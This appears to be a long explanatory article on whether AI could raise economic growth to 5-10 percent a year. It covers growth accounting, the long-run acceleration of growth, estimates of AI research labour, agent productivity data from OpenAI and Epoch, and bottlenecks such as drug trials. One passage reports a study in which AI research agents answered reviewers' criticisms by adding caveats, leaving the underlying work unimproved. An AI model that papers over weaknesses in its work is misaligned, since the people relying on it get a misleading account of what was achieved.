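Jones describes his version as a back-of-the-envelope calculation. The split between "more people" and "larger share of workers in research" is especially uncertain because it depends on γ. He sets γ at one-third and assumes that the labour force grows by 1 percent a year, which attributes 0.3 points of growth to rising population. With γ at 0.6, the estimate that corrects for researcher quality, population growth would account for 0.6 points and the rising research share for only 0.4. The method also assumes that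 ideas come from research, so it can't test that theory.

### Why growth would probably slow without AI

Everything in the table except population growth has a ceiling. The average worker had 4 years of schooling in 1900 and 13 by the end of the century, but people can't spend their whole lives at school. Americans born in the 1970s received almost 14 years, about twice as many as those born in the 1880s, and later cohorts seem to have received slightly fewer. The share of the population in work rose from 55 percent in 1950 to about 62 percent, largely because more women took jobs, an increase that can't be repeated. Spending on research, software and entertainment has risen from about 1 percent of GDP in the 1930s to more than 6 percent, and this share must also level off at some point.

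Once those sources run out, only population growth would still raise output per person, by 0.3 percent a year on Jones's figures.

Jones thinks these trends could continue for another 50 or even 100 years, and growth would fall only gradually after they stopped. If the share of workers in research stopped rising today, his formula implies that the contribution of ideas to growth would take nearly 30 years to fall halfway from 1 percentage point to 0.3.

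The slowdown may have already begun. The number of researchers in the United States grew by 3.4 percent a year from 1981 to 2003 but by only 2.1 percent a year from 2003 to 2018. Across the OECD, growth in the number of researchers fell from 4.1 percent to 2.8 percent. Including China and Russia removes most of the decline, though some Chinese research went into catching up with the frontier rather than advancing it.

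Population growth is slowing too. A population needs about 2.1 births per woman to replace itself without immigration, and high-income countries average about 1.7. If the number of researchers eventually shrank, idea growth would fade to zero. Starting from today's idea growth of 1 percent a year, if the number of researchers fell by 0.5 percent a year, Jones's equation and his estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find imply that the stock of ideas would never exceed about 1.9 times its present size.

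Several changes could postpone this slowdown. Fewer than 10 million of the world's more than 7 billion people work in research. As China, India and other countries develop, the number of researchers could rise three- to sevenfold, which Jones estimates might add 0.2 to 0.4 points to annual growth over a century. Women made up less than 12 percent of US inventors in 2016, and he cites an estimate that removing the barriers they face could add up to 0.3 points. Together these changes could replace much of the lost growth, but growth would still be far below 5 percent.

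Forecasts that assume little help from AI are correspondingly low. Fernald (2016), in *Reassessing Longer-Run U.S. Growth*, expected output per person to grow by well under 1 percent a year in the longer run, mainly because of schooling and an ageing population. Jorgenson, Ho and Samuels emphasised the plateau in schooling and projected that output per hour would grow by 1.3 percent a year. According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, government agencies and private forecasters now typically expect total GDP to grow by 1.7 percent a year in the long run, or a little over 1 percent per person. Growth has recently been faster, partly because of the boom in AI investment.

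Part of AI's contribution would therefore replace growth that the economy would otherwise lose. If growth without AI fell to 1 percent, AI would have to add 4 percentage points, rather than 3, to reach 5 percent. If the economy were still growing at 2 percent in the 2040s, that would not show that AI had failed, because AI might be supplying half of that growth.

### Ten thousand years of acceleration

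Growth looks much less steady over longer periods. Around 10,000 BC the world had about 4 million people, and the population grew by less than 0.005 percent a year. By 1700 there were 610 million people, and the growth rate was 0.3 percent. By 1960 there were 3 billion, and the rate was 2 percent. These estimates come from *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993), a paper on why growth sped up as the population rose.

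In Kremer's explanation, when a poor farming society found a better way to grow food, the extra food mostly supported a larger population rather than making people richer. More people meant more potential inventors, and because ideas are nonrival, everybody could use what they invented. Technology then improved faster, and the population grew faster still. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, the population's growth rate should be proportional to its size, and for most of history it roughly was. Each additional billion people was associated with annual population growth about half a percentage point higher.

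Kremer also compared five regions that lost contact with one another when the seas rose at the end of the last ice age. Davidson notes that their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BC. Chance alone would produce a perfect match once in 120 times.

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a similar relationship to total world output, y, since 10,000 BC. Leaving out random shocks and depreciation, it is

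growth rate of y = s × y^B

where s is a constant. Roodman estimates B at 0.55, so each doubling of the world economy raises its growth rate by almost half, and the next doubling takes about a third less time. An endless series of ever shorter doublings fits into a limited number of years, and in this model output becomes infinite. The median date is 2047.

The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues made the same kind of calculation for population in 1960, perhaps as a joke, and arrived at Friday 13 November 2026. But world population is a little over 8 billion and growing by less than 1 percent a year, while Kremer's relationship would put growth at more than 4 percent.

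Infinite output is physically impossible, and Roodman doesn't treat 2047 as a forecast. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest. Output might grow enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or it might collapse if growth destroyed something the economy depends on, such as natural resources.

The old data are also weak. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) describes how researchers built the main series. The researchers borrowed heavily from one another, and much of the data for the years before 1500 goes back to a single 1978 population atlas, so agreement between the series is not independent evidence that they are right.

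Even if the figures are right, growth may have jumped once, around the industrial revolution, instead of rising smoothly for millennia. Growth at that time was faster than Roodman's model predicts, which supports this view. A single jump would make it harder to extrapolate to explosive growth this century but, as Davidson points out, it would not rule out another jump.

### Why the acceleration stopped

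From about 1880, families in the richer countries had fewer children as their incomes rose, a change known as the demographic transition. More output no longer led to more people, which broke the feedback loop from ideas to population and back to ideas. Kremer's fuller model accounts for this: population growth rises with income in poor societies and falls with it in rich ones.

By Kremer's account, growth in output per person rose from about 0.5 percent a year to 2 percent over the nineteenth century and then levelled off. The 150-year trend therefore begins at about the time the loop broke, and a chart starting in 1800 would show growth speeding up.

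Davidson argues that AI could restore the feedback loop between output and ideas, because a richer economy can buy more computers even if its people don't have more children. More output would pay for more AI systems, which would find more ideas. This works only if AI can take over nearly all of the work that now limits research. If it can't, the supply of capable people will continue to limit progress, as it has since 1880, and growth will probably be around 2 percent or less.

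Jones, who put the chart of steady growth in his doctoral thesis, admits he is biased towards the pessimistic view. He still expects AI to change the economy profoundly over the next 25 years, though not necessarily the next five. He calls another long period of 2 percent growth the worst case.

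## How far could AI scale the production of ideas?

Sustained economic growth of 5 to 10 percent a year would require research input to grow by 14 to 29 percent a year. The world has just under ten million researchers, and their number grows by at most about 4 percent a year, so AI would have to supply most of the remaining growth in research input.

### Counting AI researchers

Most estimates treat AI as a workforce and work out how large it could become. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the usual method, in which the amount of AI labour equals the computing power that runs the models multiplied by how efficiently they use it. A third factor converts this labour into people:

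researcher-equivalents = computing power × AI work per unit of computing × human work that each unit of AI work replaces

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates how fast the first two factors are growing. It estimates that computing power for running models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and it uses prices to estimate gains in efficiency. In late 2022 OpenAI charged $20 for a model in its GPT-3.5 series to process a million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Less than three years later, a model that scored better on a general-knowledge test cost about 4 cents for the same number of tokens. The price fell 500-fold, or roughly tenfold a year.

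If developers used all of these gains to run more copies of a model with the same abilities, the number of copies could grow 25-fold every year (2.5 × 10). Developers could also make the models more intelligent, which this calculation leaves out, so Ord regards this kind of calculation as something of a lower bound.

The calculation also counts one gain twice. Prices fall partly because computing gets cheaper, by a factor of about 1.35 a year according to MacAskill and Moorhouse, and that doesn't make the models more efficient. Removing this effect lowers the 25 to between 18 and 19. Prices can also fall because AI companies accept thinner profit margins.

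Newer figures from the research group Epoch AI lead to much the same result. Epoch estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year by mid-2026, down from about sixfold in 2023. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that prices for a given level of AI performance are falling faster than those of any other transformative technology in history, and Epoch puts the fall at about 13-fold a year. Removing the part of that fall that comes from cheaper computing, then multiplying by the 2.5-fold growth in computing power, again gives about 24-fold a year. The capacity to run AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out long tasks on a computer, grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026 because newer chips suit this work better. Epoch expects that pace to slow.

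However, Epoch measures performance by benchmark scores. A cheap new model may match an expensive older one on these benchmarks and still be worse at research.

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate how fast AI research effort would grow once AI contributed as much thinking to research as all human researchers together. In their conservative scenario, developers can no longer scale up training, AI doesn't speed up its own development, and the other trends slow by about 30 percent. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. In the aggressive scenario, it grows 25-fold a year.

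On this basis they think AI would probably deliver a century of technological progress in ten years. They set λ (the effect of doing more research at the same time) at 0.75 and the returns to research at about 0.31, close to the 0.35 used above. With these values, a century of progress in a decade would take about 600 times as much research by the end of the ten years. They raise this to 10,000 times to allow for experiments and equipment, which is still far below ten million times. Growth of 5 to 10 percent is a much easier target, because it requires ideas to grow at two and a half to five times the usual pace rather than ten times.

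Comparing 25-fold growth with 4 percent exaggerates the difference, because the 4 percent counts only people, and human researchers also get better computers and software every year. Fast growth in AI's contribution also makes little difference while that contribution is small. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine starting with 100,000 expert-level AI researchers, about 1 percent of the number of human researchers. If AI effort then grew fivefold a year, total research effort would grow by 8 percent in the first year, 22 percent in the second and 78 percent in the third. AI's contribution could therefore grow from marginal to more than the target requires in about three years, provided AI can replace the work of human researchers.

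### What is an agent's workday worth?

The third factor, how much human work a unit of AI work replaces, is the least certain. Epoch's upper estimate is that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist, assuming they run on cheap models. If one in a hundred did research, there would be nearly 20 million AI researchers, about twice the number of human ones. But we can infer little about their output without knowing how much an agent achieves in a day.

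OpenAI's agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per company researcher per calendar day in October 2026, 11 times as much as in May, according to company data reported in Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Including weekends, that is about 40 agent-workdays a week for each researcher, who works about five days. If each agent-workday is worth a fraction q of a person's workday, agents multiply research labour by roughly 1 + 8q, or by nine if q is 1.

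Answers from OpenAI's own researchers seem to imply a much lower q. The company asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, and the median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). If a team of six with agents does as well as a team of ten without them, the agents multiply its labour by 10/6, or about 1.7. That makes q about one-twelfth, so about twelve agent-workdays are worth one human workday.

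| Value of an agent-workday compared with a person's | Research labour compared with no agents | Long-run gain in ideas if all research gained as much (γ = 0.35) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9 times | 2.2 times |
| 46% (share of 2–4 hour tasks done unaided) | 4.7 times | 1.7 times |
| 8% (implied by the staff survey) | 1.7 times | 1.2 times |
| 1% | 1.1 times | 1.03 times |

The same number of agents can therefore increase research greatly or hardly at all. The second row is optimistic because it leaves out the effort of checking the agents' work.

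The survey measures opinion, and its respondents work for the company that makes the agents. Another internal poll suggests a higher multiple. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers would rather have the newest model than a mid-career engineer plus a 2024 model. If an engineer is worth as much as a researcher, that would put the multiple above 2.

OpenAI's measured progress has sped up much less than its use of agents. On OpenAI's version of an Epoch index of AI capabilities, its best models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about 17 percent faster than Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year for the field since late 2024. The two figures come from different versions of the index. Most of the growth in agents came after May 2026, so it may not have shown up in finished models yet. Still, the comparison does not support the first row of the table.

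Agents also cost money. In October, the median OpenAI researcher's agent use came to $2,400 a day at list prices, which would be about $550,000 over a year of 230 working days. OpenAI presumably pays less than list price to run its own models. But an outside laboratory with a fixed budget would gain only if that money bought more useful research when spent on agents than on people and equipment.

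### How well does AI do research today?

The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed tasks for the company's research staff without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. Some of the increase may reflect a change in which tasks staff delegated.

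Success varied widely with the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of assignments to monitor model training, but only 35 percent of assignments to launch a training run and 25 percent of assignments to write code for systems that serve models to users. By broader category, the rates were 58 percent for analysis and 43 percent for building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

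The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes what this has changed in practice. Attendance dropped at office hours where teams helped colleagues with failing experiments, and one team stopped holding them. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, though researchers also had much more computing power than a year earlier. People still had to steer the agents, intervening at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

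The main ideas still came mostly from people. The researchers who worked on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, credited every central idea to a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said their own idea started to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Another had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

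AI research is unusually well suited to this kind of help, because most of the work happens on a computer and the researchers are experts with the tools. A chemist or a soil scientist would probably gain less from the same agents.

### Tests of open-ended work

Epoch AI tested whether six AI models could do its staff's work by giving them 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results by the standard they expect of a colleague. In October the best two models scored 65 percent on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

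In a second round in November with newer models, none of the six met the employee standard on any task (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. The top score rose from 65 to 82 percent within weeks, so such results can go out of date quickly. In the research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, keep their first attempt and miss the most important findings. A report that is 82 percent right may save its editor little time if it misses the main finding.

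Hong and colleagues suggest three reasons why AI looks more capable on benchmarks. Test designers prefer tasks that are easy to grade, often compare new models with older models instead of with people, and sometimes publish tests that developers then train their models to pass.

In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a team based at Princeton tested whether AI agents could carry out a whole research project. The team gave agents the research questions from two unpublished AI papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

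The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and finished with more than half of their budget for running AI models unspent. When automated reviews pointed out weaknesses, the agents added caveats to their findings instead of trying something else. Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred the approach they had taken themselves. Even so, the failures were mostly of judgement and persistence, which more copies of the same agent would not obviously fix.

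### Proofs and discoveries

Mathematics gives a very different impression. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's Claude model, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) in the newsletter Understanding AI. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). An internal OpenAI model had already solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that had been open for about 90 years, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one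 workday*.

AI models have produced results in other sciences too. The blogger thezvi writes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. A sister model, Mythos 5.2, found a new way to predict the structure of capsids, the protein shells that can carry gene therapies into the body. It accurately modelled 28 of the 34 capsids it attempted in Anthropic's tests, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

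AI can produce original ideas, including some that people had sought for generations without success. But mathematics is a favourable case. The problem is already stated, the work needs no laboratory, and a computer can tell for certain whether a proof is right. A model can therefore make a huge number of attempts, and people need to look only at the one that passes. Most research has no such check. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes narrow capabilities, such as doing well on measurable research tasks, from the broad ones that much of the economy needs. Narrow capabilities could advance rapidly without the broad ones.

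An idea's scientific importance also differs from its effect on output, and the growth equations include only the effect on output. The proof of a famous conjecture may do nothing for output for decades, while a much less exciting result from OpenAI would count immediately. The Tribune reports that one of the company's models helped improve the software that serves its models to users, which cut the cost of serving them by 20 percent.

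### More papers, more ideas?

Studies of scientists who use AI mostly count papers, because papers are easy to count. The largest, by Hao and colleagues, used papers from 1980 to 2025 to compare natural scientists who adopted AI with those who didn't. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) summarises their finding that adopters published about three times as many papers, while the range of topics shrank by 4.6 percent.

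Productive scientists, and those with large teams, may be more likely to adopt new tools, so a threefold difference doesn't show that AI tripled anybody's output. A trial that assigned the tool at random would avoid this problem, but researchers would still have to measure the value of the work as well as its volume.

The preprint server arXiv, where scientists post papers before journals have reviewed them, shows that the number of papers can grow much faster than the amount of useful research. It received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier. That is growth of around 41 percent a year, well above the 29 percent a year by which research input would have to grow for 10 percent economic growth. If each paper still represented as much useful research as before, the world would already be on course for economic growth of more than 10 percent a year.

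The people who run the server saw, among other things, more "thin papers of narrow scope". In October they began limiting each submitter to two papers a month as a stopgap, but submissions still rose that month, to 42,152. A large number of weak papers can even reduce useful research, because good scientists have to spend time reviewing them and finding the valuable ones.

AI may also change which questions scientists study. It works best where data are plentiful, so it can draw researchers towards subjects that are already well explored, which economists call the streetlight effect. But AI can also make new areas easier to study. AlphaFold2, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins. Hill and Stein, cited by Bazzichi and colleagues, found that after its release, basic research increased on proteins whose structures had been unknown, compared with those whose structures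 were already available.

Bazzichi and colleagues also model an effect of AI that works through competition between firms. AI makes it easier to combine ideas from distant fields, which is risky but can produce large advances. But rivals have AI too, so they can replace a new product sooner. At first, automating more research tasks leads firms to aim for bolder inventions. Beyond some point, the threat of replacement pushes them back to small improvements. Knowledge may still grow faster overall because these improvements come more often, although in some of their simulations its growth slows. The model is theoretical, and there is no estimate yet of where the turning point lies.

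### Duplication and judgement

Even if each AI researcher were as good as a person, a hundred times as many researchers might not produce ideas a hundred times as fast, because some would duplicate others' work. The exponent λ accounts for this duplication. If λ is 0.75, as MacAskill and Moorhouse assume, a hundred times as many researchers produce ideas about 32 times as fast, compared with only ten times as fast if λ is 0.5.

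AI could make duplication worse. Thousands of copies of one model have the same training, so they are likely to try the same things first. Scientists who all consult the same few models may also choose similar projects. But Ekerdt and Wu attribute about half of what looks like duplication to the falling average ability of researchers, which wouldn't affect copies of a model. Agents could also avoid repeating work by keeping a shared record of failed attempts, which human researchers rarely publish.

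Duplication also makes the growth target harder to reach. If AI systems duplicated one another's work so much that λ fell from 1 to 0.5, γ, the returns to research, would fall from 0.35 to about 0.17. Research input would then have to grow about 29 percent a year to sustain 5 percent economic growth, and about 57 percent to sustain 10 percent.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider a more pessimistic case, which they credit to the economist Phil Trammell. Each doubling of the research workforce adds only the same fixed amount to the growth rate, because the extra researchers soon run out of work they can do in parallel. Ten million times as many researchers would then raise TFP growth from 1.5 percent a year to just under 20 percent. The same formula implies that about 7 times as many researchers would raise growth to two and a half times its present rate, and about 200 times as many would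 raise it to five times its present rate. All of these figures leave out the rising difficulty of finding ideas. With that included, growth would eventually fade even if the research workforce grew by a constant percentage every year.

Poor judgement about which problems matter also reduces research input. Suppose a good scientist picks a worthwhile problem one time in five, and an AI system only one time in fifty. Even if the AI systems carry out their projects flawlessly, it takes ten of them to produce as much of value as one scientist, and somebody has to read ten times as many results to find it. Drug development shows signs of this. Bazzichi and colleagues review studies which find that AI speeds up discovery most for moderately novel drugs, and in firms with enough expertise to weed out false leads.

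People can supply the judgement and leave the rest to AI, which is roughly how OpenAI works now. But then the number of people with good judgement limits how much AI research is worth doing. An experienced scientist might direct five or fifty agents, but probably not 50,000 unless the agents can also judge which results deserve attention.

### Would the supply be enough?

Research input that grows 14 percent a year increases 3.7-fold over a decade, and at 29 percent a year it increases about 13-fold. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, AI research effort exceeds the first multiple in one year and the second in two years. Over a decade it grows ten-million-fold, which would take more than 120 years at 14 percent a year, or about 63 years at 29 percent.

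AI effort could grow so fast that it would sustain much higher economic growth even if it were a very poor substitute for human research. If AI effort grows fivefold a year, each 1 percent rise in it would need to increase research input by only 0.08 percent to sustain 5 percent economic growth, or by 0.16 percent to sustain 10 percent.

The gains visible today are far smaller, but not trivial compared with the target. If agents made all research 1.7 times as productive, as the OpenAI survey implies for that company, they would supply about four years of the research growth needed for 5 percent economic growth, or two years of that needed for 10 percent. To sustain even 5 percent, AI would have to provide another gain of the same size about every four years. Nobody has shown a gain that large across all research, which includes clinical trials, field studies and engineering as well as code.

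If computing and efficiency continue to improve at anything like their recent pace, a shortage of AI researchers is therefore unlikely to keep growth below 5 percent. A fraction of 0.08 is a modest requirement, but it has to hold while AI effort grows a thousandfold and then a millionfold. If some essential part of research doesn't speed up, the fraction shrinks towards zero as AI effort grows, just as faster cooking eventually stops helping a restaurant that is short of waiters.

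## Which parts of research would stay slow?

Some research tasks take time however quickly AI comes up with ideas. A biologist, for example, has to grow cells before testing a hypothesis on them. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Northwestern University economist Benjamin Jones works out how much such tasks would hold back research as a whole.

### Research as a set of tasks

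Benjamin Jones treats a research project as a set of tasks, such as choosing a question, running an experiment and analysing the results. People can do all of them and machines can do some. His machines include AI, but also microscopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators. AI's effect on progress then depends on three quantities:

- the share of the tasks that AI performs
- how productive AI is at those tasks, compared with people and for the same money
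- the strength of the bottlenecks, or how much a slow task holds back the rest. This is the elasticity of substitution σ again, applied to research tasks, and a lower σ means stronger bottlenecks.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested that economists should study the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a task, and how soon. In Benjamin Jones's model, a small improvement in machines speeds up progress only in proportion to their share of research spending, s:

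percentage rise in the flow of new ideas = s × percentage rise in machine productivity

If M is the average productivity of machines at their tasks and dA/dt is the rate at which new ideas arrive, then d log(dA/dt) / d log M = s, where s is the machines' share of research spending. Wages make up about two-thirds of research spending, so s is about one-third. If machines became 3 percent more productive, new ideas would arrive about 1 percent faster.

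Large improvements help less than this rule suggests, because the tasks that haven't improved take up more and more of the budget. If σ is 0.5 and machines become k times as productive, the flow of ideas is multiplied by

1 / (1 − s(1 − 1/√k))²

With s at one-third, machines ten times as productive speed up progress 1.7-fold, and machines a hundred times as productive speed it up twofold. Even infinitely productive machines can't speed it up more than 2.25-fold, which would lift growth from 2 percent to 4.5 percent at first. With returns to research of 0.35, growth would then fall back toward 2 percent, leaving the stock of ideas about a third larger than it would have been.

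Much of the non-wage third also goes to buildings, materials and instruments that AI can't replace. A perfect AI that did only half of the machine tasks would speed up progress by just 44 percent, so growth would start at 2.9 percent.

### When AI does half the tasks, or 90 percent

AI can achieve much more by taking over tasks that people do now. In a 2026 talk at the San Francisco Fed, *AI in Research & Development*, Benjamin Jones imagined AI doing half of all research tasks instantly, perfectly and for free. With σ at 0.5, progress would still only double, because the other half would take as much work as before.

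That example assumes everyone stays in the same job. In his paper, laboratories instead move the money they save to the remaining tasks. If AI takes over half the tasks, each remaining task gets twice the effort, and progress quadruples.

| Share of tasks AI does perfectly | Speed of progress if people and money stay put | Speed if they move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
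| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |

The table starts from research done entirely by people. Benjamin Jones also assumes that existing machines become infinitely productive, so his figures are 2.25 times those in the last column. He gets a 9-fold speed-up if AI takes over half of the tasks people now do, and 225-fold if it takes over 90 percent. Which column is more accurate depends on the field. A programmer can move from writing code to checking it, but having ten times as many nurses doesn't shorten a one-year trial to five weeks.

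Machines wouldn't have to do every research task to raise growth to 5 percent. Suppose they already do half of the tasks and become ten times as productive. By his formula, they would then have to take over about a quarter of the tasks people do now to multiply progress by 2.5, which would raise growth from 2 to 5 percent. To multiply progress by five and reach 10 percent growth, they would have to take over nearly 60 percent.

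Sustaining 5 percent growth would be harder than reaching it, because research input would have to keep growing by 14 percent a year. Once AI is nearly perfect at the tasks it does, improving it further adds nothing, so it has to keep taking over new tasks. With a constant budget and people free to move to the remaining tasks, the share of tasks left to people would have to halve about every eleven years. For 10 percent growth, it would have to halve every five and a half years.

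### How strong are the bottlenecks?

Benjamin Jones takes his σ of 0.5 from a 2019 study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated how team members' contributions combine in hundreds of scientific and technological fields. σ was below 1 in every field, with a median of about 0.5. But the study covered only teams of people, and machines' contributions may combine with people's differently. If σ were 0.75, the limit would rise from 2.25 to about 5.

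He also points to tools that already far exceed human abilities. Statistical software can run a regression on a million observations in seconds, a task that would take a person a lifetime by hand, yet economists' understanding of the economy doesn't seem to be improving ten times as fast as before. He admits that such progress is hard to measure. The software may also have offset a slowdown that would otherwise have happened as ideas got harder to find.

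### Drug development

Developing a drug takes almost two decades. The first two durations in the table come from The Scientist's *Understanding the Drug Development Process*, and the others, which cover 2011 to 2020, come from *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*.

| Stage | Typical duration |
|---|---|
| Discovery | about 6 years |
| Preclinical laboratory work | 2 to 3 years |
| Phase I trial (is it safe, and at what dose?) | 2.3 years |
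| Phase II trial (does it seem to work?) | 3.6 years |
| Phase III trial (is it better than the alternative?) | 3.3 years |
| Approval | 1.3 years |

If AI eliminated the first two stages, more than ten years would remain. For rentosertib, a drug for the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, the company Insilico Medicine used AI both to pick the protein the drug acts on and to design the molecule. That work took about 18 months instead of the usual four to five years, according to *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*.

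Trials of rentosertib in people began in 2021. The Phase III trial started in September 2026, and its patients take the drug for 52 weeks. The trial's leader expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well (Insilico Medicine, 2026). On that schedule, the drug will have spent eight or nine years in trials and review.

Drug development has not become faster across the industry. The median time from first trial to approval rose from 8.9 years in 2024 to 10 years in 2025 (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). IQVIA's *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026) attributes the delays to slow patient enrolment, longer trials and gaps between trials.

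The long wait between the start of trials and a drug's release postpones any increase in new drugs, but doesn't by itself limit how many arrive each year. If ten times as many good candidates entered trials every year from now on, ten times as many drugs could come out each year from the mid-2030s. The cost of trials limits how large that increase can be. Nine companies in *Research and development investments for biologics independently developed by US biotechnology startups* raised on average 24 percent of their capital before trials began. If work before trials also makes up 24 percent of costs, and AI did all of it perfectly and for free, Benjamin Jones's formula gives a speed-up of only about 1.7 times.

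### Mathematics and software

Mathematicians don't have to wait for trials, and programmers can often test new code within minutes. If AI could perfectly do the work that accounts for 95 percent of spending in such a field, the same formula would give a 400-fold speed-up.

*AutoResearch AI* (2026) finds that automated research has advanced much faster in the computational and formal sciences than elsewhere, and attributes this to favourable conditions rather than general scientific ability. AI research is a mixed case. It takes place on computers, but testing new methods uses a lot of computing power (*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, 2026).

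### The burden of knowledge

Research is also slow because people must learn a lot before they can contribute. As knowledge accumulates, each person can master a smaller share of it, which Benjamin Jones calls the burden of knowledge. Researchers respond by specialising and working in larger teams. The Wright brothers designed their aeroplane as a pair, but designing and manufacturing a modern jet engine takes people from about 30 PhD disciplines.

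Specialists find it hard to change direction. Hill and colleagues found that the further researchers moved from their earlier work, the less impact their new papers and patents had. This "pivot penalty" was larger in the 2010s than in the 1970s.

AI might relieve the burden of knowledge because language models train on text from every field, so they can combine ideas from more fields than any one person would know. Google DeepMind's GNoME, a more specialised model, learned from the known stable materials and proposed about ten times as many new ones. If the burden of knowledge is one reason ideas get harder to find, relieving it would increase both the amount of research and the returns to it.

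For now this is mostly a hope. Scientists who adopt AI have so far covered a slightly narrower range of topics. They also find AI's mistakes hardest to spot outside their own field, where they would need its help most. An AI system with a 2 percent error rate does very well in an exam, but a rocket may explode if 2 percent of its parts are wrong.

### Replacing experiments, or choosing better ones

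The slow parts of research may get faster. A calculation can sometimes replace an experiment, as when AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape. Software of this kind has already shortened the early stages of drug development. Zasocitinib, which chemists found using physics-based simulation and machine learning, is awaiting a decision from the US regulator, expected in early 2027, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). No drug that AI discovered or designed had full US approval by October 2026, though people disagree about which drugs count.

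Better ideas can also make each experiment more likely to succeed. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* reports that molecules from AI-focused companies passed Phase I trials 80 to 90 percent of the time, well above the historical average. Their Phase II success rate was only about 40 percent, no better than usual. *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland 2026) reports the same pattern among small drug companies, with 75 percent success in Phase I and no advantage in Phase II. Both samples are small.

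This is probably because Phase I mostly tests the molecule, and AI is good at designing molecules. Phase II tests whether acting on the chosen protein helps patients, which depends on biology that scientists don't understand well. At the usual rates, about 70 percent of drugs pass Phase I, 33 percent pass Phase II and 25 to 30 percent pass Phase III, so six or seven in a hundred pass all three. Raising the Phase I rate to 85 percent would add only one or two more per hundred. The Phase II rate is more important to watch, because doubling it would double the number of successful drugs from the same number of Phase I trials.

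AI can also shorten the trials a little. Axios' *AI brings savings to clinical trials* (2026) reports a Tufts University analysis that found AI agents could save about ten weeks in developing a cancer drug. That is about 2 percent of ten years.

Much more time can be saved when everyone makes speed a priority. Medicines for infectious diseases typically spend 7.3 years in clinical development, but two COVID-19 vaccines took eight months, according to *Factors associated with acceleration of clinical development for infectious diseases*. Governments and companies can't prioritize every drug this way, and a disease that develops over years takes longer to study than a fast-spreading virus.

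Even so, trials account for only part of the wait. *Timelines of translational science* traced new drugs back to the first research on the technology behind them. The median time from that research to the first approval was 36 years, and trials typically took only eight of them. AI could save much more time in the decades before trials than in the trials themselves, but the benefits would take longer to appear.

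### Laboratories that run themselves

AI can also do some of the physical work by controlling robots. Freedom Bunker's *China’s New ‘AutoDNA’ AI Lab Needs Humans For Just Two Chores* (2026) describes a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents design and run DNA experiments from a single typed request. The system can operate more than 20 types of equipment and ran concurrent procedures 3.2 times faster. People only restock the chemicals and service the machines.

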